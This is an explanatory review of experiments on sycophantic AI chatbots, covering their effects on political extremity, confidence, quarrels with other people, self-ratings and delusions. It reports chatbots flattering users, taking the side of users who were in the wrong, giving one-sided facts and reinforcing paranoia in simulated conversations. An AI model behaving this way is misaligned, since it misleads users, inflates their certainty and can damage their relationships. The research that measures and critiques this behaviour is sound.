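Selected evidence is a good explanation for the political effect that Rathje and colleagues attributed to one-sided facts. If a chatbot tells Ana about three studies that link stricter gun laws to fewer deaths, and she assumes they are typical of the research, she should become surer of her view. If it only calls her view thoughtful, she has learned nothing about gun laws, and the models predict no change in her confidence. A disagreeable chatbot that cites studies on the other side should make her less sure for the same reason.

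Explaining extremity requires one more assumption, because the models describe how probable a person thinks a claim is, while participants rated how much they agreed with a policy. Ana's position will become more extreme only if greater confidence that gun laws save lives also makes her want stricter ones. That seems likely for many people, though someone could be certain that a moderate policy is best.

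The models don't explain why people rated themselves as more intelligent or empathetic after talking with a sycophantic chatbot, because a study of background checks isn't evidence about Ana's intelligence. Researchers could extend the models by treating praise as evidence about the user. If Ana took a compliment for an impartial opinion, she would think more highly of herself, even though the chatbot would have complimented anyone and its praise should count for no more than 8-10-12 did. But Batista and Griffiths measured only whether people found the rule and how sure they were of it, so their experiment can't distinguish this explanation from a temporary improvement in mood.

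## Do ordinary chatbots have the same effect?

Ordinary chatbots often agree with people too readily, but experiments have not shown that they make people's political opinions more extreme. In one large experiment, an ordinary chatbot even moved people away from the option they had been leaning toward. A chatbot's effect seems to depend largely on how one-sided its arguments are.

### The default chatbot in the original study

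Prithvi Iyer reports in Tech Policy Press that the default version of GPT-4o did not make people's views significantly more extreme in experiment 1, although Rathje and colleagues had predicted it would. Iyer concludes that the default model did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot.

That conclusion goes too far. If the margin of error was about 2 points, as in the earlier estimate, a 1.5-point rise with the default chatbot would not be statistically significant, even though it would be more than half the 2.68-point rise with the sycophantic one. Iyer's article also describes research in which ordinary models affirmed users' actions 50% more than humans did, so a default chatbot isn't necessarily neutral.

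Experiment 2 tested the default version of GPT-5. The abstract and the press coverage give no result for it, but Conlon and Schwardmann write that Rathje and colleagues found "no effect of standard models" on the four political issues. GPT-5 therefore seems to have had no detectable effect either.

If the default chatbot had raised extremity by 2.68 points in both experiments, the chance of failing to detect it both times would be less than one in ten under the same assumptions. Its effect was probably smaller than 2.68 points, though not necessarily zero.

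A default chatbot in an experiment may also differ from the product people use at home. Researchers usually reach a model through its API, the connection software developers use, rather than through the ChatGPT website or app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared the two routes in 56 conversations of 20 turns each about delusional and conspiratorial ideas, and found large differences in how the models behaved. Consumer chatbots may also remember things about their users. This could make them more sycophantic, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a short user profile increased inappropriate agreement.

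### Ordinary chatbots and policy opinions

A much larger experiment, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), also tested how ordinary chatbots affect people's political opinions. In it, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from 0 to 10 before and after talking with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The 65 proposals covered taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the design of AI chatbots. Three quarters of the participants discussed the proposals, and the rest talked about travel.

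The researchers compared the results with deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers the same questions before and after reading balanced material, discussing it in small groups and questioning experts. After people talked with a chatbot, their average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls. Unlike the polls, though, the chatbots did not bring people's opinions closer together.

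| Change in the spread of opinions (standard deviation, 0–10 scale) | |
|---|---|
| Deliberative polls | −0.13 |
| Chatbots, questions about US politics | +0.11 |
| Chatbots, questions about AI | +0.10 |

The increase from before to after the conversations was statistically significant, but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07). If the chatbots had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up about 7% of the time. The gap between Democrats and Republicans hardly changed.

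These results don't rule out a small polarizing effect. On a scale from 0 to 100, the increase for political questions would be 1.1 points, before subtracting any change in the travel group. This increase isn't directly comparable to the 2.68 points in experiment 1, because spread and extremity can change separately. If everyone moved from 70 to 80, they would all become more extreme, but the spread would still be zero.

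### Choices in 30 tasks

Conlon and Schwardmann studied what people do rather than what they think of a policy. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults, each of whom completed 10 of 30 tasks. The tasks included sharing money with a stranger, investing, estimating a tax bill and deciding how much boring work to take on for pay. In many of them, participants' earnings depended on their choices. Each task had four steps:

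1. The participant read about the decision and stated which way they were leaning.
2. The researchers assigned them at random to no chat, a baseline chatbot or a more sycophantic chatbot.
3. Participants with a chatbot talked to it for between two and a half and four minutes. The suggested opening message told it which way they were leaning.
4. The participant made a final choice and rated how certain they were of it.

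The baseline chatbot ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic chatbot had the same instructions plus a one-sentence instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

The main measure was the gap between people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose Ana leans toward giving a stranger a lot of money and Ben leans toward giving little. If the chatbot makes Ana more generous and Ben less so, the gap grows. If it moves them away from their initial leanings, their choices get closer together, which is called depolarization.

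| | Baseline chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the participant's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap, compared with no chat (standard deviations) | −0.22 | −0.03, not significant |

Without a chat, the two sides ended up about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so the baseline chatbot closed about a fifth of the gap. Both sides moved by about the same amount. The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in 10 of them the change was significant at a lenient 10% threshold. Chance alone would produce about three significant changes across the 30 tasks, counting both directions. The gap widened significantly in only one task, which was about how much people would pay for two bags of coffee.

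The figure of 0.22 probably overstates how far people's thinking moved. Three tasks offered only two options, so people could only keep their leaning or switch, and even random switching would make the two sides look more alike. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with ratings of how likely each option was to be the better one, the overall effect was in the same direction but fell to 0.13.

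Conlon and Schwardmann described the tasks to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and asked what a sycophantic chatbot would do. About 82% predicted that it would push the two sides further apart. In fact, the advice brought people closer together, and making it more sycophantic weakened this effect. Only six of the researchers predicted both results.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute this result to the chatbot being informative as well as sycophantic. They think its objections to people's views were more likely to be new to them than its supporting arguments. They also suggest that a little flattery may make people more willing to listen, and that people may discount a chatbot's praise as they would an advertisement.

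Two results support the explanation about information. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking with the baseline chatbot. People who had initially misunderstood a task, and so presumably had more to learn, also moved further from their leaning than those who had understood it, though this difference was not significant. The more sycophantic chatbot moved people less far from their leanings, whereas it would have moved them further if they had noticed the flattery and reacted against it.

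The experiment's results on certainty are closer to those of Rathje and colleagues. The baseline chatbot made people more certain of their final choices, and the more sycophantic one increased certainty further. The more sycophantic chatbot also reduced errors by less than the baseline did, though this difference was not significant in every analysis. The added sycophancy therefore seems to have made people more certain without making them more accurate.

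Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models, and every one gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The baseline chatbot was more sycophantic than about 65% of these models and similar to ChatGPT. But its replies were usually about two sentences long, and the results might differ with the longer answers that people often get from chatbots.

### Four versions of one model

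Naveed and Fain compared a default chatbot, GPT-5.4-mini, with more and less sycophantic versions of the same model. They first tested the versions on a benchmark that gives the model a user's opinion and a choice of two answers. The default version sided with the user 71.7% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. The objective version, instructed to judge claims on their merits, did so 54.8% of the time, and the strongly sycophantic version 89.5%.

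The researchers also had a simulated user repeatedly challenge the model's answers to factual questions. The table shows how often each version ended with the right answer. It also shows the results when 200 people discussed three policy topics with these versions.

| Version | Right answer after challenges | Opinion changed | Opinion became more extreme | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
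| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The versions behaved very differently, but people changed their opinions about equally often with each. Opinions also became more extreme about as often with the default version as with the sycophantic ones. The default version may already have been sycophantic enough to have the same effect, or none of the three may have had much effect. Naveed and Fain had no comparison group that talked about something else, so their experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

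With only about 150 discussions for each version, the experiment could not rule out modest differences in opinion change. If every discussion were independent, the margin of error for a difference between two versions would be about 11 percentage points. But each person gave three answers, which probably resemble one another, so the margin would be larger and could reach about 19 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 37% to 42%, the researchers would have needed about 1,500 independent discussions for each version.

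The result on confidence is more suggestive, but it is based on few cases. Confidence fell in roughly 20 discussions with the objective version and 5 with the default one. That difference was significant, but the test across all four versions was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056). Confidence also fell more often with the strongly sycophantic version than with the default one, which is hard to explain if agreement protects people's confidence.

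The sample was large enough to detect differences in how people felt about the chatbots. On a five-point scale, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It averaged 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default version, and also scored lower on trust. Naveed and Fain could not tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the chatbot expressed it.

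### Simulated users and real comments

Researchers can test far more conversations if an AI model plays the user. The journalist John Burn-Murdoch did this for a Financial Times article published on March 28, 2026, "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite." He suggests that AI chatbots may be more like radio and television, which favored the views of elites and experts, than like TikTok, which amplifies radical voices. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) reproduces the passage.

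According to the news site Hvylya, the simulated users discussed 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large American survey. Half had political views based on those of real Americans, and the chatbots knew nothing about the politics of the other half. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, nudged users toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the center-left. All of them moved hardliners on both sides toward more moderate positions, even when they knew the user's politics.

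James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains how Burn-Murdoch calculated these nudges:

new position = 0.8 × user's position + 0.2 × position of the chatbot's reply

The formula assumes that people move a fifth of the way toward whatever the chatbot tells them. Burn-Murdoch cited a study to support this, but Rosen-Birch objects that it tested chatbots instructed to persuade people and didn't find that ordinary chatbots shift everyone by 20%.

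The formula also makes it hard for hardliners to become more extreme. Someone at 95 on a scale of support for gun control might get a reply at 85, full of arguments for stricter laws. The formula moves them to 93, which counts as moderation, though a real person might end up more committed after reading those arguments. Burn-Murdoch's analysis is therefore evidence that chatbots' replies are less extreme than hardliners' views, but weaker evidence that reading them makes hardliners more moderate.

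*AI Pandering* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2026) also used simulated users, but it tested how much ChatGPT and Grok adapt to a user's politics. A DeepSeek model played five characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment progressive, and discussed immigration, elections and vaccines with the chatbots in a confrontational, curious or sympathetic tone. The researchers repeated each of the 15 combinations of character and tone 100 times. They compared which sources the chatbots recommended, whether the chatbots came to agree with the user and how confident they were about factual claims. The chatbots tended to adopt the user's partisan framing.

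The simulated users, though, were told to argue until they had either convinced the chatbot or decided that it would never agree. Most people don't use chatbots this way, so the audit may show more adaptation than occurs in ordinary conversations. Bisbee and colleagues also ran a more realistic test by looking for the pattern in WildChat, a collection of real conversations.

The audit and Burn-Murdoch's analysis can both be right. A chatbot might give a reply at 65 to a user at 90, and a reply at 35 to a user at 10. The replies would differ by 30 points to suit the users' politics, but each would still be more moderate than the user who received it. By Burn-Murdoch's formula, the users would move to 85 and 15. If both had received a reply at 50, they would have moved further, to 82 and 18. In this example, sycophancy weakens the chatbot's moderating effect without reversing it, much as it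 did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

Neither of these studies measured whether a real person's views changed. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) comes closer by comparing comments posted on an online platform before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' comments more conservative. Comments written with AI help also tended to shift toward the political stance of whatever they replied to. But people who ask ChatGPT to write a comment may post something more partisan than they believe, and other events could have contributed to the change.

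### Why do the results differ?

Instructions to flatter explain part of the conflict. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, adding one sentence of instructions removed most of the depolarization, with the same models and tasks. But the instructions cannot explain the whole conflict, because the more sycophantic chatbot in that experiment still did not push choices further toward people's leanings than no chat did, whereas the sycophantic chatbot in experiment 1 made opinions more extreme.

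The best-supported explanation is the balance of arguments. Across Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, each additional percentage point in the share of arguments supporting the user went with a change of about 0.011 standard deviations toward polarization. At that rate, the depolarizing effect would disappear when about 80% of the arguments supported the user, and a chatbot that gave only supporting arguments would polarize people by about 0.2 standard deviations. This is an extrapolation, but it fits the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots had different effects on extremity only when they supplied facts. The share of supporting arguments also predicted people's choices better than flattery did. Researchers could test this explanation directly by counting the arguments on each side in the conversations from Rathje and colleagues' experiments.

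Ordinary chatbots don't always provide enough balance. In the number-rule task, people did no better with the default chatbot than with one told to confirm their guesses.

The difference between opinions and choices may also matter. Most people have heard the arguments about gun control many times, but few have thought about how much to invest in a particular fund, so a chatbot is more likely to tell them something new about the investment. This fits Hewitt and colleagues' finding that ordinary chatbots did not bring policy opinions closer together. It also fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that the baseline chatbot changed people's choices but did not significantly change their confidence that the best choice lay on the side they had been leaning toward.

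On the other hand, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in depolarization between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with and without a correct answer. If people simply resisted advice about their values, the moral tasks should have shown less. But none of the 30 tasks was about a dispute as familiar and partisan as abortion, and Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy could have stronger effects on questions tied to people's identity.

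Differences between models are a weaker explanation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, found that GPT-4o was notably more sycophantic than GPT-5. But experiment 1 and Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment both used GPT-4o, so the choice of model can't easily explain their different results. Hewitt and colleagues also found that their six models had very similar effects on opinions.

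How firmly people state their views could matter more. The UK AI Security Institute found that models were more sycophantic when users wrote "I am convinced" than when they wrote "I believe." The messages Conlon and Schwardmann suggested to participants used the milder phrase "I'm leaning toward." If Ana told an ordinary chatbot that she was convinced gun control saves lives, it might give her fewer opposing arguments than those participants received, and so moderate her view less.

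## Does the effect reach beyond politics and beyond one conversation?

Discussing a real dispute of their own with a sycophantic chatbot also made people surer that they had been in the right than discussing one with a critical chatbot did. But in a three-week experiment, people who talked regularly with a sycophantic chatbot did not end up rating themselves significantly higher than people who talked with a neutral one. The research on delusions available by mid-2026 does not show that sycophancy causes psychosis, a condition in which people lose touch with reality.

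### How much more often do chatbots take the user's side?

The main evidence on quarrels comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). *Science* published it on March 26 and corrected it in April; the figures below are from the March version. Before running experiments on people, the researchers measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do.

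| | Number of texts | Models' endorsement rate | Human endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | About 87% | 39% |
| Reddit posts whose authors were in the wrong, according to other users | 2,000 | 51% | 0% |
| Statements about harmful or dishonest actions | 6,560 | 47% | No comparison |

The Reddit posts came from r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The human rate is zero because the researchers picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so it doesn't measure how often people side with one another in general.

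Cheng and colleagues write that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, but the 49% is a gap in percentage points. On the requests for advice, humans endorsed the user 39% of the time and the models about 87%, which is a gap of 48 points and about 2.2 times the human rate. A rate 49% higher than the humans' would have been only about 58%.

The size of the gap also depends on which replies are counted. An AI judge sorted the replies into explicit approval, explicit disapproval, implicit approval and neutral, and the researchers calculated the rates from the two explicit categories alone. They had good reason to, because human checkers agreed with one another on 84% of the explicit cases but only 49% of the time when they used all four categories. But this left out most of the data. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee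 and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the same research, reports that 369 human replies explicitly approved of the user's action, 574 explicitly disapproved and 2,046 did neither.

Explicit approval made up about 12% of all human replies and 25% of the average model's. The models still approved about twice as often, but the gap is 13 points instead of 48. Two of the smaller models approved no more often than humans by this count. The evidence that chatbots side with users more than people do is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular size of the gap. The researchers tested these models between March and August 2025, several generations ago.

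### Quarrels with other people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply about it. In one dispute, someone visiting their brother at Christmas tells their parents about a new pregnancy, three weeks after the brother's wife had a miscarriage. The Reddit forum had condemned the person in each dispute, while GPT-4o's reply had supported that person. Half of the participants read a sycophantic reply saying they were not in the wrong, and half read a critical reply saying they were.

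In the third experiment, participants recalled a conflict of their own, such as leaving a sibling off a party guest list. They discussed it with a sycophantic or critical version of GPT-4o for eight turns.

Participants then rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated how much they agreed that they should apologize, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the conflict.

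| | Participants | How much more right people felt with the sycophantic version | How much less willing they were to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | 2.04 points | 1.45 points |
| Imagined dispute, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points | 1.03 points |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | 1.04 points | 0.49 points |

In the live chat, people rated how right they were at about 5.2 on average with the sycophantic chatbot and 4.2 with the critical one. The differences were larger for imagined disputes, perhaps because people had no memories to compare with the reply.

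Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author changed these effects significantly. People trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but it influenced them no more than the same reply attributed to an AI. The effects also appeared in the messages people wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had read a critical reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

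These effects look larger than the political ones. A difference of 1.04 points is about 17% of the range of a seven-point scale, while the results for the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots in the gun control experiment were about 5 points apart. The comparison is rough because the scales and questions differ, but the difference has a plausible explanation. Ana, the invented supporter of gun control, has heard other people's arguments about guns for years. If she tells a chatbot about a fight with her sister, the chatbot has only her account, and nobody else is there to correct it.

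In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical chatbot did. Rathje and colleagues blamed similarly one-sided facts for more extreme political views. In both cases, the chatbot may make people more certain partly by leaving things out. However, Cheng and colleagues did not vary this omission separately from the chatbot's approval, so their experiments can't show which mattered.

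Participants rated the sycophantic versions' replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted their competence and morals 6–9% more, and were 13% more inclined to use them again. In written comments, though, only about 7% of people volunteered that the chatbot was objective or unbiased after sycophantic replies, compared with 8% after critical ones. Rathje and colleagues asked every participant about bias and found a large difference in favor of the sycophantic chatbot. The results may differ because people can think a chatbot is fair without mentioning it.

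### Was the critical chatbot a fair comparison?

The version that Cheng and colleagues call "nonsycophantic" was critical of the user, not neutral. For the live chat, the instructions printed in their preprint set each chatbot's judgment in advance. The sycophantic chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical one had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

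The 1.04-point difference could come from approval, condemnation or both, as with the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots in the political experiments. The experiment can't show how much each contributed, because participants gave their ratings only after the conversation and every group had one.

It is also unclear which group judged itself more accurately. For the imagined disputes, the critical reply at least matched the forum's verdict. But for the live chats, the researchers asked about conflicts in which reasonable arguments could support either side. A participant who had behaved well would still have faced eight turns of disapproval from the critical chatbot, and would have been wrong to think less of her conduct as a result.

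Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison, explaining that people often took neutral replies as approval, which would have blurred the contrast. They also found that GPT-4o and GPT-5, when continuing the same conversations without special instructions, endorsed users about as often as the sycophantic chatbot did. On this view, the live chat compares something close to an ordinary chatbot with one that tells users they are wrong. That comparison is useful to a company deciding how its chatbot should behave, but it doesn't show that Ana would be surer of herself after talking with an ordinary chatbot than after talking with nobody.

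*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, on which Cheng and Lee also worked, includes an additional experiment with 1,099 people. Compared with a conversation with a neutral chatbot, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. Blaming someone else is different from feeling right, but the two are close enough that this result suggests part of the effect in the *Science* experiments came from the criticism.

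### What changed at once

For their main research, Ibrahim and colleagues ran five preregistered studies between January and April 2026, with 3,075 participants and 12,766 conversations. All the chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o. That model tends to agree with users anyway, so for the neutral chatbot, the researchers had the model write a reply and then used a second pass to remove any validating language.

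They report many of their results in standard deviations. If two groups differ by 0.73 standard deviations, a random member of the higher group will score above a random member of the lower group about 70% of the time. For a difference of 0.20, the figure is about 56%, and for no difference it is 50%.

After one conversation about a personal problem, people rated the sycophantic chatbot 0.73 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for making them feel valued, 0.54 higher for emotional support and 0.39 higher for giving them certainty about what to do. Their ratings of the two chatbots for information and practical advice did not differ significantly.

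A separate study asked 592 people to imagine discussing the same problem with a friend, partner or relative. Those who had just talked with the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort (by 0.18 standard deviations) to make that person understand them. They also felt more strongly (by 0.26 standard deviations) that they had already discussed it enough. Both differences are small, but they point to a harm that the political experiments couldn't detect. If Ana feels she has finished discussing the fight with her sister, she may never hear from the friend who would have told her to apologize.

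### What changed over three weeks

In the longest of the five studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one that pointed out flaws in their reasoning, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. They chose from topics that involved something possibly unwise they were considering or had done, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so that uncritical approval could do some harm.

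| Sycophantic compared with neutral chatbot | Difference, in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for friends and family over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.19 lower | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
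| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 higher | No (p = 0.08) |

Social satisfaction dropped from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale. People didn't see their friends less, but their friends may have compared less favorably with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt that others understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points, but the difference was only 0.13 points in the sycophantic group.

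Feeling understood by the chatbot was also the only reaction that grew over the three weeks, even though it kept no memory of earlier conversations. People's mood after each session and their certainty about their own perspective stayed level or declined slightly. If the effect of each conversation had added to the last, certainty should have risen.

People felt more certain after talking with the sycophantic chatbot than with the challenging one, but no more certain than with the neutral one. Being challenged therefore seems to have lowered certainty in these conversations more than affirmation raised it. In the gun control experiment, by contrast, certainty rose by about 4 points with the sycophantic chatbot. The difference may be due to the topics, because a chatbot can support a view on gun control with studies the user hasn't read but has few new facts to offer about the user's own friendship.

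### Do inflated self-ratings last?

The three-week study measured a version of the better-than-average effect that Rathje and colleagues had studied, and found no significant increase. This is the best evidence against the fear that months of compliments would steadily inflate people's opinion of themselves, but it is limited. With about 340 people in each group, the study can't rule out an increase of up to roughly 0.2 standard deviations, which is as large as the effect on social satisfaction. The estimated effect on people's tendency to rate themselves above friends and relatives was also in the direction one would expect from flattery.

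The result also doesn't show that the original finding was wrong. Participants rated themselves before the first conversation and at the end of the study, but not right after each chat, so their self-ratings might have risen for an hour each time and then fallen back, or never risen at all. A temporary rise would fit the explanation that a pleasant conversation briefly improves people's mood. The comparison was also different, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, while the earlier difference may partly reflect lower self-ratings after a disagreeable chatbot.

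The three-week study was about personal advice rather than politics, so it does not show whether small shifts in political extremity add up over many conversations. Chatbots that remember their users could also have stronger effects than the ones in this study, which started each conversation with no memory of earlier ones.

People would probably choose to keep using a sycophantic chatbot. In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without knowing which was which, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with about a third if they had had no preference. Rathje and colleagues had shown only that people prefer agreement to disagreement. Here, many also preferred it to neutrality, mainly because they felt better understood. This is consistent with the experiments in which extra sycophancy made a chatbot no more popular,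 because those started from ordinary chatbots, which already agree with people a good deal.

### The claimed link to delusions

Some press reports describe heavy users who, like Eugene Torres, developed delusions. In *Characterizing the spiral*, Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) reviewed the research and distinguished the claim that chatbots can worsen an existing illness from the claim that they can bring on delusions in previously healthy people. They regard the mechanism as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

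Individual cases are hard to interpret. The review describes a published case of new psychosis in which the patient relapsed after both returning to the chatbot and stopping antipsychotic medication. Either could have caused the relapse.

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) proposed that a chatbot and a user can amplify each other's beliefs. They tested the idea in 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, who began by asking whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of a lunch. The other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. More paranoid messages from the user tended to be followed by more paranoid replies from the chatbot, and more paranoid replies by more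 paranoid messages from the user.

This shows that the loop can occur between two language models. No people took part, and the researchers had told some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues describe many aspects of their proposal as speculative. Like the models of delusional spiraling, this work gives a reason to look for the effect in people.

Real conversations are more informative about severe cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analyzed logs from 19 people, containing 391,562 messages. The paper gives two figures for the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic, one above 70% and the other above 80%. But its definition of sycophancy was broad and included summarizing what the user had just written, which chatbots also do in harmless conversations. The researchers also selected people who reported psychological harm and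 left out logs without signs of delusion. Without similar logs from people who stayed well, nobody can tell whether the chatbots in these cases were unusually sycophantic.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis, suggests that such conversations are rare. The researchers used automated tools to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance because the chatbot confirmed a story of persecution. The researchers wrote of "potential" because a transcript often doesn't show what the user came to believe. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, so user ratings are a poor way to detect them.

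OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Augustin and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about half a million people. The estimate doesn't measure how many of them became ill because of the chatbot. Among more than 800 million users, many would have psychosis or mania even if chatbots had no effect.

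The experiments by Rathje and colleagues can't fill this gap. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that stays fixed despite conflicting evidence. The participants' political views were not fixed, since they moved by a few points on average, and moved the other way when a chatbot disagreed. Becoming slightly surer about gun control is an ordinary change of opinion, and no measurement links it to the first stage of an illness.

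Such experiments are also far too small to detect an effect on a rare illness. Suppose one person in a thousand would normally develop psychosis during some period, and sycophantic chatbots doubled this to two in a thousand. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The gun control experiment had about 271 in each group, so it could neither reveal such a risk nor rule it out.

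## What could reduce the effect, and what would it cost?

The most promising way to keep a chatbot from making people's political views more extreme is to have it give evidence from both sides. A company that did this might not lose many users, because people seem to enjoy a chatbot's validation more than its one-sided facts. Changing the tone of the replies or labeling them as AI-made did not help in experiments, and researchers have tested most other remedies only on models, not on people.

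### Would a less sycophantic chatbot lose users?

In the abstract of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues warn that people's preference for validating chatbots may make it hard to introduce ones that open them up to new perspectives. Cheng and colleagues call this a perverse incentive, since the behavior that does harm also keeps people coming back. The argument has three premises:

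1. People prefer chatbots that agree with them.
2. Agreement makes their views more extreme, or makes them surer that they were right.
3. People will use a chatbot less if they enjoy it less.

If all three are true, a company that reduces sycophancy will lose users to a rival that doesn't.

People prefer agreement to criticism, but in the experiments that tested it, making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic did not make it more popular. A company would therefore gain little by adding flattery, though it might lose users by removing the flattery already there. The evidence of harm is also stronger for chatbots instructed to flatter than for ordinary ones.

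The link between enjoyment and use has been tested the least. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would use the chatbot again, which measures only intention. Naveed and Fain counted the messages people exchanged with each of four versions of their chatbot and found no significant difference. People averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with the objective version and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one, even though they liked the objective version less. But Naveed and Fain paid the participants, who couldn't switch to another chatbot, so the result is weak evidence of what customers would do.

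People in the industry have described problems with both honest and flattering chatbots. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports former Microsoft manager Mikhail Parakhin's claim that developers deliberately trained a model to be sycophantic after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model "too sycophant-y and annoying."

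The argument also treats agreement as a single thing. Rathje and colleagues concluded from experiment 3 that one-sided facts made views more extreme, while validation made the conversation enjoyable. If they are right, a company could balance the facts, keep some of the validation and lose few users. Experiment 3 could not test this, because none of its chatbots combined validation with facts from both sides.

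### Giving people different facts

Two experiments on people support changing the evidence users see. In the number-rule task from *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, people were more than three times as likely to find the rule when shown random examples as when shown examples that fit their guess. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, a friendly chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings when about 38% of its arguments opposed those leanings. Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic version, so in that experiment the more balanced chatbot was not obviously less popular.

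A balanced answer gives Ana, the invented supporter of gun control, a fair sample of the research, even if most of it supports her view. If nine of the ten good studies on a question reach the same conclusion, a chatbot that describes one study from each side is also misleading, because it makes the evidence look evenly divided.

The company has to decide which studies are good enough to include, and users on both sides may object. The hostile media effect suggests that Ana and her neighbor Ben could each see the same balanced reply as slanted against them. A fair sample can also leave people less certain than they wanted to be. In the number-rule task, random examples sharply lowered people's confidence, and most people still didn't find the rule.

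A simpler approach is to tell the model to be objective. Naveed and Fain tested a version that was told to be objective and to keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason. People's opinions became more extreme less often with this version than with the default one, but the difference of about nine percentage points could be due to chance.

The instructions did not make the model less knowledgeable. On a general knowledge test in which users expressed no opinion, the objective version answered 53.0% of the questions correctly and the default version 54.3%. But people trusted the objective version less and were less satisfied with it.

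Naveed and Fain also looked for a practical benefit. They had 198 other people write two emails, one a complaint to a property manager about noisy neighbors, and revise them after getting feedback from one of the four versions. People added about 15 words on average with the objective version and 7 to 9 with the others. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The emails were short and fairly easy to write, so honest criticism might help more with harder work.

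### Changing the tone or the label

Neither a machine-like tone nor an AI label significantly reduced the influence of sycophantic replies in the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The Decoder concludes that attempts to counteract the effect "failed entirely."

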